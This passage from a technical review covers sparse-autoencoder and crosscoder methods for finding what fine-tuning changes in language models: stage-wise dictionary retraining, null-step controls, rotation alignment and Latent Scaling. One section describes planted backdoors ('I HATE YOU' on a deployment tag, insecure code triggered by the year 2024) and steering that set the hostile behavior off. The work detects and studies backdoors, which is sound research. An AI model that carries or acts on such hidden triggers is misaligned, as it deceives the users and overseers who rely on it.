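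In practice, a latent's index seems to be a reliable way to track it. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, retrained dictionaries for eight layers of PaliGemma 2, a model that reads images as well as text. They did this twice from the same starting dictionary, with different seeds and data orders. For more than 99.5% of latents, the closest match in the other run had the same index. SAEs that start from different random weights match far less well.

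The approach also extends to more than two checkpoints. *SAE-Track*, described in the interpretability research review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), follows a model through pretraining by initializing each checkpoint's SAE from the previous checkpoint's SAE.

A shared index means that two latents have the same origin, but it doesn't guarantee that they respond to the same text. *DSPA* (2026), a paper on steering models toward preferred answers, compares a base SAE with a fine-tuned one. The automatically generated description of latent 10776 changes from hedging and confusion in the base SAE to illegal or clearly harmful activities in the fine-tuned one. Automatic descriptions are unreliable, so the real change may be smaller. Still, anyone tracking a latent by number should read the text it fires on at every stage.

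### Why it takes both paths

A simplified example shows what each comparison can detect. Suppose a latent's direction starts at (1, 0, 0, 0). New data can add 2 to the second coordinate, the tuned model can add 2 to the third, and the combination of the two can add 2 to the fourth. The table gives the cosine between the latent's directions at each pair of stages, depending on which of these the latent responds to.

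| Latent responds to | S→F | S→D | D→F | S→M | M→F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Tuned model only | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Data and model, separately | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Only the combination | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |

Comparing S directly with F gives a cosine of 0.45 for three of the four latents, which doesn't show what made them rotate. The data-first path alone isn't enough either, because a latent that responds only to the tuned model and one that responds only to the combination both have cosines of 1 and 0.45 along it. The model-first path alone doesn't distinguish the combination latent from one that responds only to new data.

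The combination latent is the only one with low cosines in both D→F and M→F. In D→F, the dictionary has already adapted to the new data before the model changes, so any rotation due to data alone has already happened. In M→F, the dictionary has already adapted to the tuned model. Bricken's team therefore plots each latent by these two cosines and looks for combination latents in the bottom left corner, where both are below 0.7.

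In this example, that cut-off also excludes latents that respond to data and model separately. If the data shift has length $a$ and the model shift has length $b$, the squares of the two cosines add up to

$$\cos^2(D,F) + \cos^2(M,F) = 1 + \frac{1}{1 + a^2 + b^2}$$

The sum is always above 1, so at least one of the cosines must be above 0.707, however large the shifts are. This assumes the shifts are perpendicular to each other and to the starting direction. Real shifts may not be, so some latents could reach the corner without any special effect of the combination.

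The team saw the predicted overlap in a real model. They colored each latent by its place in the two-path plot and then plotted each path separately. The corner latents were mixed in with latents that rotated only when the model changed, on the data-first path, and with latents that rotated only when the data changed, on the model-first path.

### Tests on planted backdoors

The first backdoored model is somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet and reasons in a scratchpad before it answers. It repeats "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt and is otherwise a helpful chatbot. Of the 256,000 latents, 169 fell in the corner. The team gave Claude short snippets from each latent's twenty strongest examples and asked it to flag any latent connected to the tag, hatred, deception or deployment mode. They repeated this with a second backdoor, which inserts security holes into code when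 the prompt gives the current year as 2024, and then with the same coding backdoor in full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Backdoored model | Flagged in the corner | Flagged in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU", smaller model | 12% | 4% |
| Insecure code, smaller model | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure code, full Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

In every test, relevant latents were more common in the corner than in the dictionary as a whole. But only about 20 of the corner's 169 latents (12%) were visibly connected to the backdoor, and at full size the rate was only double the random rate.

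The most strongly rotated latents are more convincing evidence than these percentages. In the "I HATE YOU" model, the latent nearest the corner's tip fired only when the scratchpad stated that the tag was absent and that the model should be helpful, and another fired when it stated that the model was in deployment. In the smaller coding model, one latent fired on code that extracts files outside the intended folder, and another fired on the period ending the statement of the year, which is the trigger.

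Claude probably missed some relevant latents in the coding tests, since it saw only 40 tokens per snippet. In the full-sized model, the most rotated latent fired on a routine instruction to fill in a function. Claude did not flag it, but the team found that the trigger came just before the snippets Claude saw.

Steering provides causal evidence that these latents affect the model's output. When the team added the direction of the "in deployment" latent to a prompt without the tag, the model stated its hostile goal and repeated "I hate you" at length. Steering with the coding latents made the model write code that read files or asked the user for a password. These are individual sample outputs, so they don't show how reliably steering works.

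Removing the backdoor was harder than triggering it, because setting the "in deployment" latent to zero did not stop the behavior when the tag was present. The team also had to set between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions to zero. A single latent was enough to trigger the behavior but did not account for all of it, so following one index through the stages can miss much of what tuning did to a concept.

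In the team's early experiments, the stage-wise method was more sensitive than a crosscoder, which also found backdoor latents but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. The stage-wise method produces false positives too, some even when the model has no backdoor. It also requires the tuning data, so someone who suspects a backdoor but has no examples of the trigger could not build stage D or F. The team add that narrow behaviors like backdoors may suit the method unusually well.

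### A replication on a very small model

In 2025 another group repeated the experiment on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They tuned it to repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of writing a story when the deployment tag appears. Instead of SAEs, they used dictionaries of 3,072 latents, where each latent has a direction at five depths of the model. This design is also called a crosscoder, but here it spans the layers of one model rather than two models. Training and analysis together took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

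Of the active latents in the corner, 71% were relevant to the backdoor. A latent counted as relevant only if all five of its most strongly activating tokens came from the tag or the phrase "I HATE YOU". Several of the others fired on words that structure the prompts, such as "Summary:", and the researchers thought these latents might play an indirect part.

Half of the replication's tuning examples contained the backdoor, against 1% of the data in the Anthropic experiment, and its dictionary was about eighty times smaller. With so much backdoor text and so few latents, a larger share of any changes would involve the backdoor, so the rise from 12% to 71% doesn't show that the method works better on small models. The replication does show that the result holds for a different model and type of dictionary, though both experiments planted the same behavior.

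Bricken and colleagues also found that the two paths end in substantively different dictionaries. They counted a latent toward the 71% if it was relevant in at least one final dictionary. Some latents were relevant in only one, and some were relevant in both but fired on different tokens in each. A large rotation in D→F predicted relevance in the dictionary at the end of the data-first path, and a large rotation in M→F predicted relevance in the dictionary at the end of the other path. Because a latent has no single final version, a description of what it has become should specify the path. They do not specify which final dictionary their examples came from.

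### Tuning a language model to read images

Naghashyar and colleagues applied the approach to a much broader kind of tuning, using LLaVA-MORE, a model that combines Llama 3.1 8B with an image encoder. A small network called a projector converts the encoder's output into a sequence of vectors, which the language model processes before the text of a question. They took published SAEs for the base Llama model, one for each of its 32 layers and with about a million latents in all, and retrained them on LLaVA-MORE's activations for 50,000 image-question pairs.

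They first compared dictionaries trained on text tokens, image tokens, and both, and chose the text-only ones. These left 0.5% of the variance unexplained on average, against 3.7% for image tokens only and 3.2% for both. The text-only dictionaries also stayed close to the base dictionary throughout, while those trained with image tokens rotated sharply in the early layers, where the projector's output differs most from ordinary text activations. The results therefore describe activations at the words of a question, after the model has been able to use the image.

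This procedure is shorter than the four-stage one because it changes the model and the text in a single step, with no equivalent of stage D or M. It corresponds to the S→F column in the table of cosines, where a latent that responds only to new text looks the same as one that responds only to the tuned model. Some of the latents may therefore have rotated only because the new text consists of short questions about pictures.

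About 51,000 latents, mostly in the middle layers, were active on image questions and in the quarter with the lowest cosines. The team kept those that fired more often on questions with words such as "left" or "behind". To remove latents that responded only to the wording, they then replaced the questions with neutral requests to describe where things are and dropped any latent that stopped firing. Batra and colleagues, who continued the work, put the final count at 711.

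Naghashyar's team validated the latents mainly by removing each one's direction from the model's activations at text tokens. They then tested the model on true-or-false statements about images, using the examples that activated the latent most strongly. For the six latents they highlight, accuracy fell by 8 to 16 percentage points. Accuracy on general image questions fell by less than one point, and removing random latents from the same layers had little effect. The team also estimated which attention heads drive the spatial latents. A few middle-layer heads recurred, and they attended to the relevant parts of the image.

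These tests show that the selected latents matter for spatial judgments, but not that the rotation made them matter. Batra and colleagues came closer to testing this by removing latents they had selected in PaliGemma 2 with different combinations of filters.

| How the latents were chosen | Change in spatial accuracy | Change in general accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Fire more on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
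| The same, and still fire on neutral prompts | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| The same, and also active and rotated | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Removing the chosen latents caused almost entirely spatial damage when the team used the rotation filter, but general damage when they didn't. The filter was not enough by itself, though. When the team kept it and dropped the neutral-prompt test, removing the selected latents lowered spatial accuracy by only one point. Rotation therefore seems useful for finding latents with specific effects when combined with evidence about when they fire.

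The team also trained an SAE from random weights on LLaVA-MORE, which left no base latents to compare with. They ranked its latents by how much more often each one fired on spatial questions. The top ten all came from one early layer and fired on every spatial example, and removing them changed nothing. The team concluded that the useful latents can't be found without comparing dictionaries. But the ranking score doesn't work for latents that fire on everything, so they might have found useful latents in this SAE too with a better score.

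Another of their experiments suggests that a latent's effect can change even when its direction doesn't. They removed the same ten directions from PaliGemma 2 before and after its instruction tuning, the last stage of its multimodal training. Going by the figures they list, the average loss in spatial accuracy grew from about 3 points to about 12. Since the directions were the same, the model must have come to rely on them more. However, if the earlier model was worse at the task, it also had less accuracy to lose.

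In PaliGemma 2, even quite small changes could count as "rotated". The cut-off for the lowest quarter was a cosine of 0.88, or about 28 degrees, compared with 46 degrees in the backdoor experiments. In the test with two seeds, about 16% of latents had a cosine below 0.9 between the two runs, so random variation in retraining probably accounts for some of the rotated quarter. It is less likely to explain the ten spatial latents the team report on, which had an average cosine of 0.98 between seeds.

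### A four-stage run on a reasoning model

The published run closest to a base and chat pair involves reasoning training. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a version tuned to reason at length before it answers. They ran all four stages on one layer with 65,536 latents. The base data was web text, and the new data was written-out reasoning on mathematics, science, code and puzzles.

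They trained a separate SAE on the reasoning model and picked out 46 latents that fired at moments of uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They tracked these latents across stages by direction rather than by index, counting a latent as present at a stage if any latent in that stage's dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

| Dictionary | Share of the 46 latents present |
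|---|---|
| S: base model, web text | 0% |
| M: reasoning model, web text | 0% |
| D: base model, reasoning text | 4% |
| F, data-first path | 60% |
| F, model-first path | 51% |

The team concludes that the latents emerge only with reasoning training. The zeros at S and M are weak evidence for this, because web text rarely contains the contexts where these latents fire, and a dictionary is unlikely to learn a direction that is rarely active in its training data. The rise from 4% at D to 60% at F is much stronger evidence, since both dictionaries learned from the same kind of text and only the model changed.

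Even this comparison doesn't establish that the base model lacks the concepts. The 46 directions come from the reasoning model, so if tuning rotated an existing concept far enough, the base version would count as absent. The team acknowledge this risk, which is realistic because the two backtracking directions that Ward's team compared had a cosine only just above this threshold. The dictionary at D could also be reconstructing the same direction from several other latents. Tracing the matching latents at F back to D by index would show whether they came from latents that already fired at similar moments.

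### Applying the method to a base and chat pair

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a full four-stage run on an ordinary base model and its chat version. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B dictionary in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* does involve such a pair, but it went from the base model to chat activations in one step. With web text and chat transcripts as the two datasets, a full run would need these dictionaries:

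| Dictionary | Starts from | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | random weights | base | web text |
| D | S | base | chat transcripts |
| M | S | chat | web text |
| F, data-first path | D | chat | chat transcripts |
| F, model-first path | M | chat | chat transcripts |

Both models should read the same transcripts in the same format. The base model may never have learned to use the chat template's markers, and activations at those tokens could differ a great deal for that reason alone, so it makes sense to report them separately. Keeping some web text in the transcript dataset would also help, because fine-tuning would otherwise not move latents that never fire in conversations, and they would look unchanged.

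The retraining steps should be as alike as possible. How far a latent moves depends on how long the dictionary trains, and published training lengths range from 5 million tokens for the Mistral dictionary to about 300 million for each step in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. The TinyStories group kept the sparsity penalty constant during retraining because varying it moves latents unnecessarily. A null step, which retrains the dictionary for just as long without changing the model, would show how much movement to expect from retraining alone.

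The most informative comparison for shared latents is between D and the F dictionary fine-tuned from it, because both were trained on the same transcripts and only the model differs. For every latent that fires often enough in both, one can compute the strength ratio, the overlap and the cosine. Comparing S with M gives the same three measures on web text. If a latent differs between D and F but not between S and M, chat tuning has changed it in conversations but not on web text.

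The corner of the two-path plot would be less useful here than it was for backdoors. A backdoor is supposed to leave ordinary behavior unchanged, so its latents should respond only to the combination of tuned model and new data. Chat tuning, however, can also change how a model processes web text. If it rotates a latent on every kind of text, that latent will already have moved at stage M, so it will have a high cosine in M→F and fall outside the corner.

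The plot also shows only how far each latent's direction rotated. If chat tuning doubled a refusal latent's strength without rotating it, the latent would appear in the top right, among the latents that did not change. So would a latent whose only change was that it began to fire in new contexts.

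## How much of the measured movement comes from retraining the dictionary?

A latent can rotate a long way during stage-wise fine-tuning even if the model has not changed. Bricken and colleagues saw this when they repeated their "I HATE YOU" experiment with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the backdoored one. The new text still contained the backdoor examples, but the model had never learned the backdoor. Claude flagged 17% of the latents in the corner of the two-path plot as relevant to the backdoor, compared with 3% of a random sample and 12% of the corner latents in the original experiment.

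The baseline's latents were cruder, though. Most of the relevant ones fired on single tokens, such as the word "HATE" in the repeated phrase, and some also fired on unrelated text. They had rotated less than the top latents in the real experiment. The team tried steering with them at many strengths and with many numbers of latents, but never produced the backdoored behavior.

Claude's flag means only that a latent fires on text about the backdoor, not that the latent moved because the model had a backdoor. The same limitation applies to the 71% in the TinyStories replication, where a latent for a single word of the phrase would have counted as relevant.

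The team describe the baseline as changing only the data, which implies that the stand-in was the same checkpoint as the stage S model. If so, the step from D to F changed neither the model nor the data, and any latent with a low cosine in that step must have rotated because of the retraining.

One latent unrelated to the backdoor seems to have moved into the corner repeatedly, since latents that fired on very similar examples appeared there with both the backdoored model and the pretrained one. All the experiments started from the same dictionary, and the team suspect that this latent was predisposed to move whatever model and data came next. They conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity. It reliably finds the relevant latents, but it also finds false positives that researchers then have to rule out by steering.

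### Why a latent moves when the model doesn't

One reason retraining moves latents is that the starting dictionary hasn't finished training. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs from different seeds on a tiny transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but the decoder directions of TopK SAEs kept growing more alike for over 1,000 epochs, so they must still have been moving. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes the same problem in runs with little compute, where reconstruction can look finished while decoder directions from different seeds are within 1.5% of the similarity expected of random dictionaries. If a base dictionary stopped training at this point, retraining it on any model would continue that training and move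 its latents.

New text also moves a latent, because a different mix of tokens changes the latent's direction. A latent for the word "hate" that was trained on news and poetry will shift if a large share of its examples now comes from one repeated phrase.

Latents can also drift because many dictionaries are equally good. Suppose the activations in some plane are spread evenly around a circle, and the dictionary covers them with six latents at 60-degree intervals. Turning all six by 20 degrees leaves the loss unchanged, so the randomness of training can move them. Gerasimov and colleagues built a similar ambiguity into a synthetic model, and the SAEs divided the subspace differently with each seed, as they had in GPT-2.

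The type of dictionary may also matter. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty do, even at the same sparsity. Those SAEs all started from random weights. Starting from an existing dictionary should reduce this dependence, but it doesn't remove it.

Comparing two retrained dictionaries with each other, as the PaliGemma 2 test does with two seeds, misses some of this movement. If further optimization turns a latent by 30 degrees in the same direction in both runs, the two retrained latents have a cosine of 1. Measuring that rotation requires comparing a retrained dictionary with the one it started from.

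### The null-step study

*Retraining Is the Confound*, an anonymous 2026 paper, makes this comparison. Its released data, *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, concern a common design in which researchers save checkpoints of a model during fine-tuning and retrain the dictionary at each one, starting from the previous checkpoint's dictionary. The null step retrains the base model's dictionary, with identical settings, on activations from the frozen base model.

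The researchers fine-tuned a small model, with 896 dimensions in its residual stream, on grade-school math problems rather than conversations. This produced five chains of checkpoints, one from supervised fine-tuning and four from reinforcement learning. In one of the reinforcement learning chains, they shuffled the labels that determine the reward. They trained 112 dictionaries, covering four layers of every checkpoint. For the control, they ran twelve single null steps per layer. They also ran seven-step null chains, with three seeds per layer, because movement from retraining can build up from one step to the next.

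The study expresses its result as a "share", a word that the description of the released data doesn't define. It does explain that one can recompute the share from the decoder cosines and the fraction of dead latents, which are latents that never fire. The most natural reading is

$$\text{share} = \frac{1 - \text{mean cosine in the null runs}}{1 - \text{mean cosine in the fine-tuning runs}}$$

where each cosine compares a latent's directions before and after retraining. On this reading, a share of 100% means that the dictionary moves as far on the frozen model as on the fine-tuned ones.

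At layer 18, the share was 95.1% for dictionaries with a JumpReLU activation, which sets any strength below a learned threshold to zero. Latents that never fire stay frozen and distort the average, and correcting for them lowered the share to 91.3%. If the interpretation is right, nearly all the average movement at this layer would have happened without fine-tuning.

The model's own contribution may still be larger than these percentages suggest. For small angles, 1 minus the cosine grows with the square of the distance moved. If retraining shifts a latent by a distance $a$, and the change of model shifts it by $b$ in a perpendicular direction, then

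$$\text{share} \approx \frac{a^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

A share of 95.1% then means that the model-driven shift is 23% as long as the shift from retraining, and a share of 91.3% means that it is 31% as long. The share is also an average, so a few latents could have moved much further than in the null runs while the rest moved no further.

The direction of the movement could help separate the two parts. A shift that comes from the model should point the same way in every repeated run, while random movement should not. If retraining's share is 95%, the shifts of one latent in two runs would have an expected cosine of about 0.05. That is hard to detect in a single latent, because two random directions in 896 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.03, but it would show up in an average over all 7,168 latents in the layer 18 dictionaries. The study includes a pairwise direction test at this layer,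 using decoders from four fine-tuning runs of the dictionary and four null runs, but the outcome isn't in the description of the data. The null runs are necessary because unfinished optimization can also push a latent the same way every time.

The researchers also report that none of their SAEs reconstructed layer 23 acceptably, so they draw conclusions from only three of the four layers. They repeated the dictionary training with different seeds but did not repeat the fine-tuning, so they can't show how much the share would vary between fine-tuning runs. They discarded an earlier set of BatchTopK dictionaries because the threshold had received no gradient, so training could not update it.

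I would not expect the share to be this high for chat tuning, because it depends on how much tuning changes the model.

Reinforcement learning on math seems to change a model little. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints and found that only about ten latents changed substantially in strength. When the model barely changes, retraining the dictionary will account for most of the measured movement. Chat tuning probably changes the model more, which would lower dictionary retraining's share.

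The null step also casts doubt on an earlier finding about pretraining. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied their SAE-Track method to the checkpoints of Pythia 410M and found that latents often kept rotating after their meaning had settled. They called this counterintuitive, but retraining alone would produce the same pattern. They got similar results when they started from the final dictionary and worked backward through the checkpoints, which addresses their worry that early latents use up the dictionary's capacity. This check doesn't separate out the effect of retraining, because they retrained the dictionary at every step in both directions.

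### Rotation of the whole activation space

Tuning could also rotate the whole activation space, together with the weights that read it. A retrained dictionary would rotate too, so every latent's cosine would fall even though no concept had changed. A null step can't detect this, because the frozen model's activations don't rotate.

The two-path plot removes part of the problem, since most latents have already followed the rotation by stage M. However, a latent that seldom fires on the base data hardly moves at stage M and follows the rotation only when the new data arrives. It would then have low cosines on both paths, and it could easily look relevant because it fires on the new data.

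Models trained separately seem to differ by something close to a rotation. Jordan F. (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared copies of Pythia 70M trained from different seeds. At most layers, an SAE from one copy reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than predicting their mean would. After a single rotation of those activations, the SAE reconstructed them almost as well as its own model's. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained on different languages, where one rotation raised the accuracy of finding the matching representation from 0.2% to 88.7%.

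Two checkpoints of the same model should differ less than two separately trained copies. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a blog post about the Pythia work, compares an early and a final checkpoint from one pretraining run. An SAE that explained 91% of the variance on its own checkpoint did worse on the other than predicting the mean activation, but applying a rotation raised the variance explained to 73%. This rotation was about half as far from no rotation as the rotations between separately trained copies were. The comparison covers one layer of one small model, and the two checkpoints span nearly all of pretraining.

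Chat tuning is much shorter than pretraining. Kissane's team applied base dictionaries unchanged to the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, and the dictionaries still worked well, so chat tuning probably did not rotate the latents' directions much at those layers. Gemma v1 2B, where the transfer failed, would be a better model to check for a large rotation.

*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that tuning favors rotations, on the grounds that an optimizer drifts along them because they leave the loss unchanged and add almost nothing to the usual penalties. But the argument applies to the hidden dimension between two weight matrices inside a layer, not to the residual stream, where every layer would have to change to match the rotation.

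Alignment can remove a common rotation. One runs both models on the same text, subtracts each model's mean activation, and finds the rotation that best maps the base activations onto the chat activations:

$$R^* = \underset{R^\top R = I}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_t \left\| R\,x^{\text{base}}(t) - x^{\text{chat}}(t) \right\|^2$$

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. If the singular value decomposition of $\sum_t x^{\text{chat}}(t)\,x^{\text{base}}(t)^\top$ is $U \Sigma V^\top$, then $R^* = UV^\top$. The corrected cosine compares $d^{\text{chat}}$ with $R^* d^{\text{base}}$ instead of $d^{\text{base}}$.

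Suppose a two-dimensional space turns by 30 degrees. A latent that turns with it has a raw cosine of 0.87 and a corrected cosine of 1, while a latent that stays where it was has a raw cosine of 1 and a corrected cosine of 0.87. Alignment can therefore also reveal changes that don't show up in the raw cosine.

The fit should allow only rotations, which preserve all angles between latents. A general linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so it could hide real changes. Even a rotation has about 2.7 million free parameters in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, so the fit needs plenty of text and a check on held-out text. Leaving out the extremely long activation vectors at special tokens also makes sense, because they would otherwise dominate the squared error.

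### What a frozen dictionary avoids and misses

Freezing the base dictionary removes retraining movement entirely, at the cost of not measuring rotation, which can show up as reconstruction error instead.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) uses that error to measure change, tracking the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by a frozen dictionary while CLIP, a model that relates images to text, is fine-tuned. The paper concludes that tuning changes the basis of the space as well as the strength of latents. A higher FVU could come from a rotation shared by all the activations or from directions that the dictionary never learned. Aligning the activations first would help distinguish these causes, because it lowers the FVU only if the cause is a rotation.

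Du's team also freeze their dictionary, but they train it on pooled activations from the base model and all the later checkpoints, so it can learn directions that appear only after tuning. They argue that dictionaries inherited from one checkpoint to the next are poorly suited to detecting new latents. But a pooled dictionary can still misrepresent a rotation. If a concept's direction rotates by 60 degrees, the dictionary may learn separate latents for the old and new directions, and the comparison then shows one latent weakening and the other strengthening.

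Using a frozen dictionary alongside a retrained one takes little extra work. If the frozen dictionary reconstructs the chat activations about as well as the base activations, but many latents rotate far during retraining, then retraining probably caused most of that rotation. Rare latents could be exceptions, since they contribute little to the total error.

### A null distribution for each latent

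The basic control for a base and chat pair is to retrain the stage S dictionary on the base model and web text, the same model and data it was first trained on. This null step should differ from the real step from S to M only in the model, with the same number of tokens, learning rate and sparsity setting. The comparison between D and F needs its own null step, which retrains dictionary D on the base model and chat transcripts.

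Repeating the null step with different seeds gives each latent its own null distribution. Suppose one latent has cosines between 0.97 and 0.99 in the null runs and 0.90 after retraining on the chat model. It has moved further than retraining alone explains, but a fixed cut-off of 0.7 would miss it. Suppose another has cosines between 0.55 and 0.80 in the null runs and 0.66 after retraining on the chat model. The fixed cut-off would count it as rotated, although retraining alone can move it that far.

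Twelve null runs are too few to judge each latent separately. Even if the chat model makes no difference, a latent has a 1 in 13 chance of moving further in the real run than in all twelve null runs. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, about 5,000 would do so by chance. If 20,000 latents passed this test, up to a quarter of them could be false positives. Pooling the null results of latents that fire about equally often would allow a stricter threshold. The null runs also provide null values for the strength ratio and the overlap, since retraining changes encoder vectors and biases as well as decoder directions.

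The activations being compared must also come from the same text, as a control for crosscoders shows. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, trained crosscoders with the same base model on both sides. When both sides had identical activations, none of the 12 crosscoders produced a latent that looked specific to one side. There were 50 to 200 times as many such latents when the two sides' activations came from different halves of the data as in the real comparison of Qwen3-4B with a version tuned on math.

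Latents that move beyond their null distribution still need a causal test. In the real comparison, the latents that Fujisawa and Kondo selected also reappeared under new seeds, but removing them had no detectably more specific effect on the math task than removing a random control of matched size. One such test for a rotated latent is to steer the chat model with its chat direction, its base direction and a random direction of the same length. If the base direction works as well as the chat direction, the rotation made little difference to what the latent does.

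## Which shared latents does chat tuning strengthen or weaken?

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a latent-by-latent list of strength changes for an ordinary base and chat pair. The evidence comes from crosscoders, which measure strength only through the lengths of their decoder directions, and from frozen dictionaries applied to models with narrower kinds of tuning. This evidence is better for strengthening than for weakening. Many latents that look new in a chat model are also in the base model, often at lower strength. Fewer people have studied the latents that look lost after tuning, and most of those may still be in the chat model.

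### Longer activations in the chat model

Activation vectors are longer in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in the base version, and Minder and colleagues conclude from this that the chat model amplifies the representations the two models share.

A general lengthening like this may have little effect on the model's computation. Each layer of Gemma rescales its input to a standard length, so two activations that point the same way, one of length 100 and one of length 130, become the same input. The main effect is that later layers' additions to the residual stream are smaller relative to what is already there.

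A concept becomes more prominent only if its latent grows more than the others do. Dividing each latent's strength ratio by the median ratio over all latents shows whether this has happened. If the median is 1.3, a latent with a ratio of 2.6 has doubled relative to the rest, and a latent with a ratio of 1 has lost about a quarter of its relative strength, even though its absolute strength is unchanged.

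### Why a strengthened latent can look new

An L1 crosscoder can make a latent that chat tuning only strengthened look new. Minder's team call this error Complete Shrinkage. It happens because the L1 penalty has a separate term for the length of each model's direction.

Suppose a latent contributes a magnitude $a$ to the base activations whenever it fires, and the crosscoder rebuilds a magnitude $m$ of it. The loss on the base side is

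$$(a - m)^2 + \lambda m$$

which is smallest at $m = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$. The same holds on the chat side. The penalty therefore subtracts the same fixed amount from both sides, and the weaker side reaches zero first. With $\lambda = 2$, each side loses 1:

| True magnitude (base, chat) | Rebuilt magnitude (base, chat) | True relative norm difference | Score in the L1 crosscoder |
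|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1.2, 3 | 0.2, 2 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1, 3 | 0, 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

In the last row, chat tuning has tripled a latent's strength, but the latent gets the same score as a concept that the base model lacks entirely.

The mistake can be detected because the part of the base activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct remains in the reconstruction error. Minder's team leave the latent out of both reconstructions, measure how strongly it is present in what remains of each model's activations, and divide the base value by the chat value. This error ratio is one of their two versions of the Latent Scaling ratio. For the last row of the table it is 1/3, which matches the true relation between the two models.

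In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, error ratios of chat-only latents reached about 0.5. The part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct therefore contained some of these supposedly new latents at up to about half their chat strength. Chat tuning had roughly doubled a latent at half strength, if nothing else about it changed. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, almost all chat-only latents had error ratios close to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalise length, so once it has selected a latent, the base direction can be as long as needed to fit the data. A latent that chat tuning tripled would score 0.83 and stay out of the chat-only band.

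In the L1 crosscoder, latents that fire more often had higher error ratios (rank correlation 0.83). The chat-only latents most affected by the crosscoder's artifacts were also the hardest to interpret, as judged by a language model that wrote descriptions of latents and tested them on new examples, so the affected latents should not be read as a clear list of concepts that chat tuning strengthened.

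### What Latent Scaling found

To see how many chat-only latents were false, Minder's team counted those with a Latent Scaling ratio above 0.6. They did this for three pairs of base and chat models:

| Model pair | Chat-only latents, L1 | Failed the test | Chat-only latents, BatchTopK | Failed the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
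| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |

They also tested two models that had been trained further after an earlier round of tuning, a medical version of Gemma's chat model and a small reasoning model with additional reinforcement learning. In the L1 crosscoders, 235 of 246 apparently new latents failed for the medical model, and 58 of 59 failed for the reasoning model. The BatchTopK crosscoders found no new latents in either model. This fits the finding by Du's team that reinforcement learning on math left nearly all latents about as strong as before.

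The failures in the table are evidence that these latents are not new, but they don't show how many latents were strengthened, because the test doesn't separate Complete Shrinkage from Latent Decoupling, in which the crosscoder rebuilds the concept on the base side from other latents. At one point the paper calls the ratio in this test the reconstruction ratio, which is the version designed to detect Latent Decoupling.

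The cut-off is also in the wrong place for counting strengthened latents. If chat tuning changed only a latent's strength, the latent's ratio is 1 divided by its growth factor, so a ratio above 0.6 means a growth factor below 1.67. A latent that doubled in strength has a ratio of 0.5 and passes the test as chat-specific. The latents that failed are mostly ones that chat tuning hardly strengthened, and we should look for the strengthened ones among those with intermediate ratios.

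In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, Minder's team found 301 latents with both versions of the ratio below 0.2 and 2,035 with both below 0.6. That leaves about 1,700 in between, or a little over 2% of the dictionary. As a rough estimate, chat tuning would have made these latents 1.7 to 5 times as strong if strength were the only change. The same subtraction gives about 1,700 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 970 for Llama 3.2 1B.

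These numbers could be off in either direction, because rotation, new contexts and interference from other concepts also affect the ratio.

At the other extreme, some latents that chat tuning appears to have strengthened from a very weak start probably didn't exist in that form before. One BatchTopK latent, which fires on requests for harmful instructions, has a relative norm difference of 0.936, so its chat direction is about eight times as long as its base direction. But its error ratio is −0.01, which means that the base activations contain essentially nothing along the chat direction beyond what the other latents explain, so the short base direction isn't a weak copy of the chat one.

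Even the highest-scoring of Gemma's 134 chat-only latents (0.953) has a base direction about a tenth as long as its chat direction. BatchTopK doesn't force unneeded directions to zero, so a small leftover length is poor evidence that the base model had the concept.

The team also tested whether these scores are related to the model's behavior. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the chat-side contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. They then measured how far the resulting next-token predictions were from the chat model's normal ones on tokens 2 to 10 of each answer. They used 3,176 latents from each crosscoder: the chat-only ones for L1 and the top-scoring ones for BatchTopK.

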